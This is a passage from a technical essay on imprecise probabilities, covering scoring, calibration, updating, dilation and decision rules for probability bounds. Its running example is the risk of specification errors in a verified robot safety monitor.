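The scoring rule works badly for a yes-or-no event such as a specification error. Suppose an assessor thinks the probability of an error is 0.01, and x is 1 if there is an error and 0 if there isn't. Reporting 0 to 0.02 has an expected penalty of 0.02 + 10 × 0.01 × 0.98 = 0.118. Reporting 0 to 0, which means an error is impossible, has an expected penalty of 0.1. The rule therefore favors calling an error impossible whenever the assessor thinks it is less than 10% likely. The slides themselves warn against adopting a scoring rule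 just because it has a few attractive properties.

### Does accuracy ever require bounds?

Schoenfield uses a related argument against the claim that rationality requires bounds. She assumes that nobody can be obliged to hold a belief if another is at least as accurate whatever happens. She measures accuracy from 0 to 1 and assumes that small changes in a precise probability make small changes in accuracy. She also assumes that no coherent belief, precise or imprecise, is dominated by another that is sometimes more accurate and never less accurate.

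Suppose the imprecise belief that the coin's chance of heads is between 0.05 and 0.95 has an accuracy of 0.7 if the coin lands heads. As a single probability of heads rises from 0 to 1, its accuracy in that case goes continuously from 0 to 1, so some single probability also has an accuracy of 0.7. If the two beliefs differed in accuracy when the coin landed tails, one would dominate the other, which the last assumption forbids. They are therefore equally accurate whichever way the coin lands.

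This is a strong argument against anyone who says that accuracy requires bounds. But bounds and the single number tie on accuracy, so this step gives no reason to prefer the single number. Schoenfield argues separately that accuracy is a problem even for the weaker claim that bounds are permissible. The result also depends on how one measures accuracy. According to Carr's *Chancy Accuracy and Imprecise Credence*, some measures recommend imprecision when paired with the right decision rule, but most combinations don't have to recommend it.

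Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, in *Scoring imprecise credences*, accept that accuracy can't justify bounds but deny that this matters. They prove a version of the impossibility theorem and consider which assumption to drop. Dropping continuity doesn't help much, because the accuracy measure would then have to jump almost everywhere. They recommend requiring only that people regard their own belief as one of the rational ones, rather than the only one. Even then, every reasonable measure treats an interval as if it were some single number inside it, so a probability of exactly one half may score the same as the vacuous interval.

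They think this is fine because bounds describe the quality of the evidence. Their example is a historian who knows that President Chester Arthur wore mutton chops, and a man who believes it only because he thinks all nineteenth-century presidents did. The two are equally accurate about Arthur, but the historian has better grounds. Similarly, the assessors who guessed 0.99 for the new monitor may prove exactly as accurate as those with 1,000 past specifications. This seems the right defence of bounds. Its drawback is that an auditor has to examine the evidence to judge whether a width is honest, because the outcome won't settle the question.

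Jason Konek is more hopeful about scoring. He takes the impossibility result to reflect the nature of imprecision, and has built a family of rules that also require choosing how cautious to be. According to *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (Singh, Chau and Muandet, 2025), one version uses the Hurwicz criterion, which values an option by a weighted mix of its worst and best expected results. Konek also distinguishes making false judgements about which bets are worth taking from failing to make true ones. The vacuous interval involves none of the first error but a great deal of the second. How much each error should count depends on what the forecast is for.

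### Scoring bounds by the decisions they lead to

Newer work makes the score depend on what the forecast is used for. In *Scoring Rules and Calibration for Imprecise Probabilities*, Fröhlich and Williamson (2024) assume that someone acts on the forecast by choosing the option with the smallest worst-case expected loss, and the forecaster's penalty is the resulting loss. They prove that no other forecast does better than the true set of probabilities if one also judges performance by the worst case.

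But some other forecasts may do equally well. If the operator only has to decide whether to run the robot, reporting a probability of harm of exactly 0.02 has the same effect as reporting 0 to 0.02. The lower endpoint matters only to someone making a different decision, such as a manager deciding whether an expensive fence is worth keeping. Fröhlich and Williamson show that for every rival forecast there is some decision problem in which the true set does strictly better. This is a modest but useful reason to publish bounds, because a safety report may have many readers and its writers don't know what each of them will decide.

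Their main examples concern probabilities that actually vary from case to case, as when a forecast covers several groups of people. They leave open how to include the forecaster's own ignorance. A specification is already either right or wrong, so the whole difficulty there is how to include that ignorance.

Singh and colleagues deal directly with forecasters who are unsure, and let the decision-maker communicate with them. Telling the assessor a fixed rule in advance is not enough. A regulator who always uses the upper bound, for example, gives the assessor no reason to report the lower one truthfully. The solution is to choose the rule at random after the assessor has reported. With a Brier penalty, it could work like this:

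1. The assessor reports an interval from l to u.
2. The regulator draws a weight w between 0 and 1, having announced beforehand how likely each weight is.
3. The regulator scores the single number (1 − w) × l + w × u.

If the assessor weighs their own beliefs in the same way, the expected penalty for each w is smallest when the reported mixture equals the believed one. Since any w might be drawn, the assessor does best by reporting both endpoints truthfully. The impossibility theorem doesn't apply here because the score also depends on the random draw.

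The incentive to report honestly is tiny when probabilities are small. Suppose an assessor believes that the probability of specification error is between 0.005 and 0.04 but reports 0.005 to 0.02, and all weights are equally likely. The misreport adds an average of 0.02² / 3, or about 0.00013, to the expected penalty. To make the misreport cost the assessor an average of $1,000, the regulator would have to set the maximum penalty at about $7.5 million. The assessor must also be willing to resolve their own uncertainty with whatever weight the regulator draws, which a very cautious person might refuse to do.

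### What record could show that bounds were wrong?

One specification error can't refute an interval of 0.002 to 0.04, because the interval allows for errors. A record of many forecasts might. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) calls a series of interval forecasts calibrated if the number of events lies between the sum of the lower probabilities and the sum of the upper ones:

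Σ lower probabilities ≤ number of events ≤ Σ upper probabilities

Suppose assessors review 200 verified systems and put the probability of specification error in each between 0.005 and 0.04. They should expect between 1 and 8 errors. If 15 specifications turn out to be wrong, the upper bound was probably too low, since 200 independent systems with an error probability of 0.04 would produce 15 or more errors less than 2% of the time. Nine errors would also fall outside the expected range, but even if the upper bound were right, nine or more would occur by chance about 40% of the time, so a sensible auditor would allow some margin.

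Adding everything up can also hide mistakes. Suppose the assessors give 100 simple systems an upper probability of 0.01 and 100 complicated ones an upper probability of 0.1, with lower probabilities of 0. The overall limit is then 11 errors, so five errors would pass even if all of them were in the simple systems, where the limit is 1. Fröhlich and Williamson therefore also define calibration within groups, including groups based on the action each forecast recommends. An auditor could check the systems a regulator approved, which matter most, separately from those it rejected.

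The auditor needs to know how many specifications were wrong, which is hard to find out because a faulty specification may never cause an accident, or people may blame the accident on something else. The number of known errors is therefore only a minimum. It can show that an upper bound was too low, but not that the bound was high enough.

In the best-known count of faults in verified systems, from 2017, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three verified distributed systems, programs that run on several computers and have to keep their data consistent. They found 16 bugs. Eleven were in the unverified code that connected the verified part to things like the network and the disk, three were in specifications, and two were in verification tools. They found none in the verified protocols.

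More recent cases fit this pattern. Both bugs that fuzzing found in lean-zip were outside the proof, and the Lean bugs reported in 2026 were in the proof checker. Together, these cases are decent evidence that verification removes the faults it covers, and that an assessor is wrong to assign zero probability to other kinds. They also suggest looking first at the parts the proof doesn't cover and at the proof checker.

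These counts don't give a probability of specification error. Three faulty specifications among 16 bugs doesn't mean that 19% of specifications are wrong, because 16 is the number of bugs found, not the number of specifications examined. The shares also depend on where people searched. Fuzzing is good at finding crashes but can't reveal that a theorem is about the wrong property unless someone supplies the right property to test against. The three systems in the 2017 study were also research projects, and their developers may have taken less care with the surrounding code than a manufacturer of safety equipment would.

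A useful audit would start with a list of comparable specifications and examine each with the same care. If the true error rate were 4%, an audit that caught every error would have about a 5% chance of finding none in 74 specifications. So 74 clean results would reasonably support an upper limit of 4% on the error rate. If the audit caught only half of the errors, it would need about 149 clean results for the same support. The share an audit catches is hard to know, but its organisers could estimate it by planting some errors and seeing how many the auditors find.

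### Who chooses the width?

An assessor who fears blame can always report the vacuous interval, from 0 to 1. It passes every calibration test, and no accident can contradict it. It cannot win approval from a regulator who requires the upper bound to be below a target. But if the regulator rejects a system only when the lower bound exceeds the target, the vacuous interval guarantees approval, as does any other interval that starts at 0. Whether a wide interval is prudent or evasive therefore depends on who bears the burden of proof.

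A developer who wants approval under the stricter rule has the opposite incentive. With the cap of 0.1 on harm, the robot's monitor passes if adequacy is at least about 0.95. A developer whose honest range is 0.9 to 1 can write 0.96 to 1, and nothing that happens to one monitor will prove this wrong. Developers can exaggerate a single probability just as easily, but bounds give them more ways to do it, because someone also has to choose which distributions belong in the set. Leaving out one alarming possibility can sharply lower the upper bound on harm, and a reader who sees only the final bound might well think it is cautious.

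When an assessor's range widens or narrows, one check is to ask what new evidence explains the change. Builes, Horowitz and Schoenfield argue in *Dilating and Contracting Arbitrarily* that moving from a precise belief to an imprecise one without a reason is always irrational, but that moving the other way without one can be rational. If they are right, an assessor with a range of 0.98 to 0.999 may settle on 0.99 to get on with the job, but one who said 0.99 last month and says "0.9 to 1" today should be able to point to something that happened in between. For safety decisions, an auditor should also query unexplained narrowing, because it helps a system pass.

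Requiring developers to insure their own forecasts could provide a stronger check. Fröhlich and Williamson base their idea of calibration on insurance: a forecaster should be able to insure the losses that follow from their advice, at a price set by their own forecast, without gaining or losing in the long run. Suppose an accident with the robot would cost $10 million, and the developer states an upper bound of 0.004 on the probability of harm. The developer would then have to sell the operator full cover for $40,000. If the true probability is 0.01, the developer would pay out $100,000 on average. A developer who reported the vacuous interval, from 0 to 1, would have to charge the full $10 million, so nobody would buy the cover.

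This penalises bounds that are too low and bounds that are uselessly wide, but it works only if the developer can pay. If the true probability is 0.01, the developer keeps the $40,000 and pays nothing 99% of the time. A small company might take that gamble and go bankrupt if it loses. A regulator could require an outside insurer with enough capital, but the insurer would have to read the specification and judge for itself how likely the specification is to be wrong.

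## Do bounds tighten with evidence or stay vague?

An assessor who starts with the vacuous interval, from 0 to 1, needs evidence to narrow it. How quickly the interval narrows, and whether it narrows at all, depends on which distributions the assessor includes in the initial credal set.

### How Walley's model learns

Suppose engineers test the robot's monitor on a series of demands, and the order of the results doesn't matter. A Bayesian assessor could describe the unknown chance of failure with a beta distribution, which has two settings. One setting, t, is the probability of failure before any testing. The other, s, is the strength of that opinion, or how much data it takes to change it. After r failures in n demands, the probability that the next demand fails is

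(r + s × t) / (n + s)

This is an average of the observed failure rate, r/n, and the initial opinion, t, with weights n and s. In the imprecise beta model, Walley fixes s and lets t take every value between 0 and 1, which gives

lower P(next demand fails) = r / (n + s)

upper P(next demand fails) = (r + s) / (n + s)

Before testing, the interval runs from 0 to 1. With s = 2, after 1,000 demands without a failure, it runs from 0 to 2/1,002, or about 0.002. One failure in the 1,000 would have given about 0.001 to 0.003. The width is s/(n + s) whatever the results are:

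| Demands so far | Width, s = 1 | Width, s = 2 | Width, s = 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.091 |
| 1,000 | 0.0010 | 0.0020 | 0.0099 |

In *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model*, a set of lecture slides on the version for more than two outcomes, Bernard (2006) explains s as the number of observations needed to halve the initial width. The assessor can also treat s as a number of extra, unseen demands, counted as all successes for the lower bound and all failures for the upper. Bernard suggests setting s to 1 or 2. With s = 1, the bounds match the predictions implied by standard frequentist confidence limits, and with s = 2, the set includes the uniform prior. If s were close to 0, a single success would make the assessor nearly certain that the monitor never fails.

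The data don't determine s. Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, treats it as an attitude to risk: how ready someone is to draw firm conclusions from little evidence. Assessors who don't know their own s can ask themselves how sure they would be of the next success after 1,000 successes in a row. If they answer "at least 0.99", then 1,000/(1,000 + s) must be at least 0.99, so s can be at most about 10.

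The choice of s matters more in safety work than the table suggests. When there are no failures, the upper bound is close to s/n, so doubling s doubles the testing needed to reach a target. Lowering the upper bound to 0.005 takes 199 failure-free demands with s = 1 and 398 with s = 2. It would make sense for a regulator to set one value of s for everyone before testing starts.

Walley wanted conclusions that don't depend on how people divide the possible outcomes. After 1,000 successes, a uniform prior over "works" and "fails" gives a probability of failure of 1/1,002, or about 0.001. If the assessor splits failure into stopping late, stopping in the wrong place and not stopping at all, a uniform prior over the four outcomes gives 3/1,004, or about 0.003. Walley's upper bound with s = 2 is about 0.002 either way. Bradley reports that no single prior can meet this requirement in general, which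 is a good argument for bounds when nobody knows the right way to divide the outcomes.

### Sets that never learn

Someone who thinks any fixed s is arbitrary might include beta distributions of every strength in the set. One of them has t = 0.5 and s = 1,000,000. After 1,000 demands without a failure, it still gives a probability of failure of 500,000/1,001,000, or about 0.4995. Enough failure-free testing would bring this figure down, but for any amount of testing the set contains a stronger prior that has hardly changed. The set therefore shows belief inertia, meaning that its interval stays at 0 to 1 forever even though every distribution in it is updated on the evidence.

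The derivation is even shorter for a claim that is simply true or false. Let x be the prior probability that the specification is right, and suppose the evidence is k times as probable if it is right as if it is wrong. By Bayes' theorem,

new odds = k × x / (1 − x)

If the prior probability x can be anything from 0 to 1, the prior odds can be anything from zero to infinity, and multiplying that range by the likelihood ratio k gives the same range. Evidence with k = 1,000 would persuade almost anyone who starts with a single prior, but it leaves the interval unchanged.

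The assessor can fix this case by accepting that x is at least 0.01. The same evidence then raises the lower bound to about 0.91. One might hope that ruling out extreme opinions also works for repeated trials. James Joyce suggested something similar for a coin of unknown bias, though he didn't endorse it.

Limiting t, the initial probability of heads, does not make the bounds tighten. Vallinder proves in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* that if the set contains every beta distribution with t between, for example, 0.1 and 0.9, the interval still covers everything from 0.1 to 0.9 after any sequence of tosses, even 500 heads and 500 tails. This happens because the set still includes stubborn priors, those with s so large that the tosses barely move them. Vallinder proposes instead limiting the ratio between the beta distribution's two usual parameters. Those parameters are s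 × t and s × (1 − t), so their ratio depends only on t, and this limit fails too, by his own theorem. Bradley's cap on s works because it removes the stubborn priors.

Vallinder mainly targets a strict form of the imprecise view, which requires people to include every prior their evidence doesn't exclude. Before any evidence comes in, that means almost every prior. He concludes that such a person's probability interval for any claim would run from 0 to 1 unless their evidence logically settled it. A formal proof might settle the theorem, but no amount of reviewing would narrow the interval for the claim that the specification is correct.

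Joyce accepts inertia for the coin. He argues that people who know nothing about its bias also know nothing about how the tosses should change their minds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Walley thought a vacuous set was a suitable model of complete ignorance but not much use for anything else. Both are probably right, but an engineer who has read a specification isn't completely ignorant, and the strict view would still leave the interval at 0 to 1.

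As Vallinder acknowledges, capping s goes beyond the evidence, which people adopted sets of probabilities to avoid. If the choice of set is partly a matter of taste, precise Bayesians can say the same about their choice of prior. Moss (2020), in *Global Constraints on Imprecise Credences*, looks for the answer in constraints on the set as a whole, though Bradley points out that for coins a limit on each member is enough. Assuming that s is at most 2 seems to go much less far beyond the evidence than assuming that the probability is 0.99, but anyone making a safety case should still state the assumption openly.

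The other reply is to drop priors that predicted the data badly. Suppose an adequately verified monitor always passes a trial with a heavy tool, and an inadequately verified one passes 40% of the time. If the prior probability that the monitor is adequately verified is x, the probability of a pass is 0.4 + 0.6x. After a pass, the assessors keep only the priors that made it at least half as probable as the best prior did. That removes every x below 1/6, and updating the rest gives an interval from 1/3 to 1. With a cut-off of 0.3 instead of a half, every prior survives and the interval is still 0 to 1.

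After one trial, the cut-off almost entirely determines the lower bound. After ten independent passes, both cut-offs give a lower bound above 0.999, so the choice between them hardly matters. This method is therefore least helpful when evidence is scarce.

Vallinder discusses a cruder version with a fixed threshold, which has two further problems. It can leave the set empty, and its result can depend on the order of the evidence. Suppose the threshold is 0.1. One prior gives a probability of 0.4 that the factory bought heavier tools and 0.05 that the arm overshot, which could happen only with those tools. If the assessors hear about the overshoot first, they drop this prior because 0.05 is below the threshold. If they hear about the tools first, the probability of an overshoot rises to 0.125 before they learn of it, and they keep the prior. Comparing each prior's record on all the data so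 far with that of the best prior avoids both problems, but somebody still has to choose the cut-off.

### When evidence widens the interval

Evidence can also make an interval wider whatever the result turns out to be. This is dilation, and Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman established the basic results about it in 1993. Let H be the claim that a fair coin landed heads, and let E be an unrelated claim whose probability, e, could be anything from 0 to 1. Someone who has seen the coin and knows the truth about E reports only that H and E agree, meaning that they are both true or both false. Since the two are independent,

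P(agree) = e/2 + (1 − e)/2 = 1/2

P(H | agree) = (e/2) / (1/2) = e

The probability of heads was exactly 0.5 and is now anywhere from 0 to 1. A report that H and E disagree would have made it 1 − e, which covers the same range.

A specification review has the same structure. When a reviewer approves a specification, either it is right and the reviewer judged correctly, or it is wrong and the reviewer misjudged it. Approval therefore tells the assessor that "the specification is right" and "the reviewer judged correctly" agree. Suppose the assessor starts with a probability of exactly 0.98 that the specification is right, and the reviewer is equally accurate on right and wrong specifications:

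| Reviewer's accuracy | P(right) after approval | P(right) after an objection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| 0.3 to 1 | 0.955 to 1 | 0 to 0.991 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0.98 to 1 | 0 to 0.98 |
| 0.9 to 1 | 0.998 to 1 | 0 to 0.845 |

Full dilation requires a reviewer who might be wrong every time, which is hard to believe. The second row is more realistic, because a reviewer who shares the writers' misunderstanding could approve the specifications that contain it and object to the ones that don't. If the assessor can't rule that out, the interval after either verdict extends both above and below 0.98. Once the assessor knows the reviewer does at least as well as a coin toss, approval can't lower the probability.

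Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994), in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, note that dilation conflicts with the familiar Bayesian result that free information is worth having before a decision. With the cap of 0.1 on harm, the monitor's upper bound of about 0.002 meets the operator's target. After a free review by someone whose accuracy could be anything from 0 to 1, the upper bound would rise to 0.1 whatever the reviewer concluded. An operator who wanted to pass would therefore decline the review. *Divisive conditioning* (1997) shows that more data doesn't always prevent dilation, which can also appear in the limit of large samples in certain robust Bayesian models.

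The defence is that dilation is the correct response to the evidence. If the members of a committee all give the specification a 0.98 probability of being right but have different opinions of the reviewer, they will disagree about the specification after the approval, and none of them will have made a mistake. Before the approval, the probability that the specification is right *and* the reviewer approves it was already anywhere from 0 to 0.98, and the approval made that ignorance relevant. The Stanford Encyclopedia adds that the set after an approval differs from the set after an objection, even though the intervals are the same. If the assessor later learns that the reviewer is 95% accurate, the probability becomes about 0.999 after an approval and about 0.72 after an objection.

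This defence works for anyone who has no idea how the reviewer's verdict relates to the truth. Most assessors know more than that, and an interval of 0 to 1 after a review suggests they haven't written down what they know. They should therefore find out how good the reviewer is, perhaps by planting errors, before reading the verdict.

### When the calculation is loose

An interval can be wide because the evidence is thin or because the calculation is crude, and a reader can't tell which from the interval. *Worst-Case Probability Bounds for Finite-Horizon Safety under Moment Uncertainty* (Loureiro and Cunis, August 2026) gives examples of both. It bounds the probability that a moving system enters an unsafe region within a set time. The laws of motion are exact, and only the starting position is uncertain. Engineers know a few moments of the starting position, such as its mean and mean square,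 but not the full distribution. The credal set contains every distribution with those moments.

Their simplest system is a single number that drifts away from zero. Its starting value lies between −0.5 and 0.5, with mean 0 and mean square 0.05. The upper bound on the probability that it reaches 0.5 within the time limit is about 0.31. When they simulated one ordinary starting distribution with the same mean and mean square, the probability was 0.079.

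In this case the bound can be checked by hand. Only starting points of about 0.33 or more reach 0.5 in time. Cantelli's inequality, a standard limit on how much probability can lie far above the mean, gives

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.33²) ≈ 0.31

A distribution with 31% of its probability at 0.33 and the rest at about −0.15 reaches that limit. Nobody would expect such a distribution, but the two moments allow it. Another fact about the starting position might lower the bound, but a better computer wouldn't.

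Loureiro and Cunis's second example is a piece of debris in orbit that may enter a zone around a satellite. With six moments known exactly, the upper bound is about 0.62. When they let the moments differ from their stated values by up to 0.8%, the bound rises to about 0.91. This small change has a large effect because the variance of a position is its mean square minus the square of its mean, and here those two numbers are nearly equal. Shifting each moment by 0.8% can raise the variance along one axis from about 0.050 to 0.073, an increase of nearly half.

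For another zone, far from the expected path, the bound is about 0.52, but Loureiro and Cunis expect the true worst case to be considerably lower. Here the gap probably comes from the calculation. Their method replaces an intractable problem with a series of easier ones, each of which gives a valid but looser bound. Later problems in the series give tighter bounds but take much longer to solve. For the first zone, the bound levelled off at the seventh problem, which took 51 seconds.

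The orbital bounds also apply only to simplified physics. The method needs polynomial equations, so Loureiro and Cunis approximated gravity near the starting point, and they warn that this may compromise the rigour of the result. The 0.62 therefore doesn't account for the error in that approximation.

Engineers who get a disappointing bound can look for a distribution in the set that comes close to it. If they find one, they need more facts to tighten the bound. If they can't, and successive levels of the calculation keep lowering the bound, they need more computing time.

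### Specification errors and the shortage of trials

An assessor can apply Walley's model to a specification only by treating it as one of a series of similar specifications. For the monitor whose developers had found ten errors in 1,000 earlier specifications, s = 2 gives a probability of error between 10/1,002 and 12/1,002, or about 0.010 to 0.012. The assessors' range of 0.005 to 0.02 was wider because it allowed for the possibility that this factory differs from the earlier ones, which the formula leaves out. For the monitor that predicts where people will walk, there are no similar earlier specifications, so the model gives a range of 0 to 1. Assessors can narrow that range only by studying the specification itself.

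With no other evidence and no cap on harm, meeting the operator's target of 0.005 would take about 400 comparable specifications, all carefully audited and all correct. Few developers will ever have that many. Three other kinds of evidence look more promising. The figures used to illustrate them here are invented.

The first is an independent formalisation. A second team writes its own formal specification, and a proof assistant checks whether the two are equivalent. Suppose the whole doubt of 0.02 is about the specification. Of this, 0.004 comes from misunderstandings that both teams would share, and 0.016 from mistakes that each team makes independently. If the two versions turn out to be equivalent, both can be wrong only through a shared misunderstanding or a coincidence:

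0.004 + 0.016² ≈ 0.0043

Dividing by the probability that the versions agree raises this to about 0.0044, which meets the target even if every wrong specification leads to harm. But if the assessors can't limit the shared part, all of the 0.02 might be shared, and agreement between the teams would be no evidence that the specification is right. The second team should therefore work from different sources, such as accident reports or interviews with the people who stand next to the robot, rather than the same requirements document. Disagreement is also useful because it gives the operator a concrete question, such as whether the arm must stop within 0.3 metres or 0.5.

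Run-time checks help with model error. The robot can weigh its tool and measure its own speed, and stop if either is outside the range that the proof assumed. Suppose now that the doubt of 0.02 is entirely about the model, that 0.015 of it concerns assumptions that sensors can check, and that the checks stop the arm in time in at least 95% of the cases where one of those assumptions fails. The remaining doubt is

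0.005 + 0.015 × 0.05 = 0.00575

This just misses the target, and even perfect checks would leave the 0.005 that no sensor covers. Capping the probability of harm when the model is wrong at 0.8 lowers the upper bound to 0.0046, so the monitor passes.

The checks also create the repeated trials that specifications lack, since each working day tests the assumptions again. After 1,000 days without a breach, the upper probability of a breach on the next day is about 0.002. That is less reassuring than it sounds. With s = 2, the upper probability of at least one breach in the next k days is

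1 − n(n + 1) / ((n + k)(n + k + 1))

For a working year of 250 days, this is about 0.36. The record can't show that the assumptions will hold, so the checks must be able to stop the arm safely when the assumptions fail.

The third kind of evidence limits the probability of harm when the specification or the model is wrong. Engineers can get repeated trials by planting mistakes. They might give the monitor a wrong stopping distance, run the arm through as many approaches as it would meet over its whole period of use, and see whether a dummy gets hurt. If they do this with seven different mistakes and no dummy is hurt, the upper probability of harm from the next mistake is 2/9, or about 0.22. Multiplying that by the doubt of 0.02 gives about 0.0044, so the monitor passes. Running seven long trials is far easier than auditing 400 specifications.

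They are also easier to get wrong. The planted mistakes may be milder than real ones, and a person who trusts the monitor might step closer, which a dummy can't do. With so few trials, the result also depends heavily on s. If s is 4 instead of 2, seven harmless runs give 4/11, or about 0.36, so the monitor fails, and the engineers need thirteen harmless runs for it to pass.

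## Can people decide well with bounds?

When the assessors give only bounds, the robot's operator needs another rule to decide what to do. If the assessors can't put an upper limit on the harm that an inadequately verified monitor might do, the probability that someone gets hurt over the period of use lies between 0 and about 0.02.

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose running the robot is worth $50,000 to the operator, and an accident costs $10 million, including a money value for the injury. Running it then breaks even at an accident probability of 50,000 / 10,000,000 = 0.005, which matches the operator's limit. The operator can deploy the robot, hold it back, or pay for an independent review and deploy only if the monitor passes. The review catches 90% of monitors that would go on to cause harm and never fails any others. It costs either $20,000 or $45,000, depending on who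 does it.

| Option | Payoff if the monitor would cause no harm | Average payoff if it would | Expected value, for probabilities of harm from 0 to 0.02 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deploy | $50,000 | −$9,950,000 | −$150,000 to $50,000 |
| Hold | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Gather evidence for $20,000 | $30,000 | −$1,015,000 | $9,100 to $30,000 |
| Gather evidence for $45,000 | $5,000 | −$1,040,000 | −$15,900 to $5,000 |

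### Four decision rules

Γ-maximin, the rule behind conservative Bayesian acceptance, compares options only by their worst expected values. With the $20,000 review available, the operator gathers evidence, because that option's worst expected value is $9,100, compared with $0 and −$150,000 for the others. If the review costs $45,000, the operator holds.

A less cautious operator can use the Hurwicz criterion, which puts a weight w on each option's worst expected value and 1 − w on its best. In this example, no option gets better as harm becomes more probable, so every option is at its worst when the probability of harm is 0.02 and at its best when it is 0. The criterion therefore gives the same answer as a single probability of 0.02 × w, which is 0.004 if the operator sets w at 0.2. The rule always gives an answer, but w is as hard to justify as the single probability that the assessors refused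 to give.

The other two rules can leave several options open. Under Levi's E-admissibility, an option is acceptable if it has the highest expected value for at least one distribution in the credal set. Under maximality, which Walley favoured, an option is acceptable unless some other option has a higher expected value for every distribution in the set.

| Rule | Review costs $20,000 | Review costs $45,000 |
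| --- | --- | --- |
| Γ-maximin | Gather evidence | Hold |
| Mix with a weight of 0.2 on the worst case | Gather evidence | Deploy |
| E-admissibility | Deploy or gather evidence | Deploy or hold |
| Maximality | Deploy or gather evidence | Any of the three |

With the cheap review, deploying is best if the probability of harm is below about 0.0022, and gathering evidence is best above that. Holding is never best, so all four rules exclude it. The expensive review is never best either, since deploying beats it at low probabilities and holding beats it at high ones. E-admissibility therefore excludes it, but maximality keeps it because neither alternative beats it across the whole range.

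In *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities*, Troffaes (2007) gives an argument for choosing E-admissibility here, using six bets on a coin whose chance of heads is between 28% and 70%. Γ-maximin selects only a bet that pays 2.35 whichever way the coin lands. Maximality allows that bet and three others, while E-admissibility allows only those three. Choosing at random between two of the three, with probabilities of 20% and 80%, pays an average of 2.4 whichever way the coin lands, so there seems to be little reason to settle for 2.35.

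The same argument works against the $45,000 review. If the operator deploys with 10.3% probability and otherwise holds, the expected value is 5,150 − 1,030,000p, where p is the probability of harm. The review's expected value is 5,000 − 1,045,000p, which is lower for every p. Nobody should run a safety decision as a lottery, but the comparison shows that the review is poor value.

Engineers may still have a reason to prefer maximality, as Aughenbaugh and Paredis argue in *Why are intervals and imprecision important in engineering design?* (2006). They compare five designs whose performance depends on an uncertain quantity such as air temperature. Two are each best at some temperatures. Another performs steadily at every temperature but is never the best, so E-admissibility discards it. They point out that a designer will rarely learn enough to remove all the uncertainty, and so may want the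 steady design. This is a good reason to keep a robust option, though the robot's operator already has one, which is to hold.

Γ-maximin is easier to use because it normally gives one answer, but that answer can depend heavily on the upper bound. If the assessors raised their upper bound from 0.02 to 0.03, the worst-case expected value of the $20,000 review would fall to −$1,350 and the operator would hold. The answer also depends on the review's catch rate, which the operator may not know exactly. With an upper bound of 0.02, the $20,000 review beats holding in the worst case only if it catches at least 85% of dangerous monitors.

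All four rules agree when one option is best throughout the range. If the assessors can defend the cap of 0.1 on harm, the upper bound drops to about 0.002, and deploying is best at every probability up to that bound, so the operator should deploy without paying for either review. The choice of rule therefore matters only when the evidence doesn't settle which option is best, which is also when an operator most needs advice.

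### Accept, reject or seek more evidence

A simpler practice is to accept the system if the upper bound on the probability of harm meets the target, reject it if the lower bound exceeds the target, and otherwise look for more evidence. The first two steps are easy to defend here because the target is the break-even point. If the upper bound meets the target, deploying is at least as good as holding for every probability in the interval, and if the lower bound exceeds it, holding is better for every probability in the interval.

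The third step needs more care, because an interval that contains the target doesn't show that more evidence is worth its price. At $45,000, the review isn't. Evidence is also no use if even a favourable result would leave the upper bound above the target. After the monitor passes a review that catches 90% of dangerous monitors, the upper bound is

(0.02 × 0.1) / (0.98 + 0.02 × 0.1) ≈ 0.002

which meets the target. A review that catches only half would leave the upper bound at about 0.01, so the operator would still be undecided. An operator can do this calculation before commissioning any work.

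The practice also can never reject a system when the lower bound is 0, as it usually is for residual doubt. A developer whose monitor fails one review can propose another, and then another, and the rule never requires them to stop. Aughenbaugh and Paredis expect that the cost of more information will eventually outweigh its benefit, and that the designer will then have to make a choice that beliefs and values don't fully determine. The operator should therefore decide in advance how much to spend on evidence and what happens to the robot in the meantime. Keeping it switched off puts the burden of proof on the developer.

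### What the lower end adds

When the lower bound is 0, an operator who follows Γ-maximin needs only the upper bound to choose between deploying and holding. The lower bound becomes useful when evidence raises it. Suppose accidents with similar monitors show that the probability of harm is at least 0.008. The upper bound is still 0.02, but deploying is worse than holding at every probability in the range, and all four rules exclude deploying. The operator now has evidence of danger and should probably ask for a redesign, whereas with a lower bound of 0 they might look for better evidence about the existing monitor.

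Leaving the robot idle can also be dangerous. Suppose that without it people lift heavy parts by hand, and that the probability of a comparable injury, estimated from injury records, is between 0.008 and 0.03. If the robot's range is 0 to 0.02, the two ranges overlap and the comparison is undecided. If its range is 0 to 0.006, the robot is safer, because its upper bound is below the lower bound for lifting by hand. A fixed target of 0.005 would still keep it switched off. An assessment that reported only upper bounds would omit the lower bound for lifting, without which we couldn't make this comparison.

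A credal set carries more information than the ends of the interval. Suppose another supplier offers the identical monitor for $1,000 more. The expected value of deploying then ranges from −$151,000 to $49,000, compared with −$150,000 to $50,000 for the original offer. The same unknown probability applies to both offers, so the cheaper one is better by $1,000 whatever that probability is. Someone who looked only at the intervals could miss this and call the offers incomparable, because the intervals overlap almost completely.

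The rule that compares only intervals, which Troffaes calls interval dominance, removes an option only when its highest expected value is below another option's lowest. For n options, it takes 2n calculations of lower or upper expected values, while maximality takes n² − n. With 20 options, that is 40 calculations instead of 380. Interval dominance never removes an option that maximality or E-admissibility would keep, so an engineer can safely use it to shorten a long list before applying either of those rules.

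### Elga's two bets

In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (2010), Adam Elga argues that a perfectly rational person can't have imprecise probabilities, because neither these rules nor any others give an acceptable account of how such a person should act.

Adam Elga imagines offering someone two bets on a claim H, such as "it will rain tomorrow." Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 otherwise. Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 otherwise. The person knows in advance that B will follow A, and learns nothing about H in between. Accepting both bets guarantees a gain of $5, so refusing both is a mistake however likely the person thinks rain is.

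Someone with a single probability p for H values the bets at

A: 15 − 25p

B: 25p − 10

Bet A is worth taking when p is below 0.6, and bet B when p is above 0.4. Every p satisfies at least one of these conditions, so a person with precise beliefs never has reason to refuse both.

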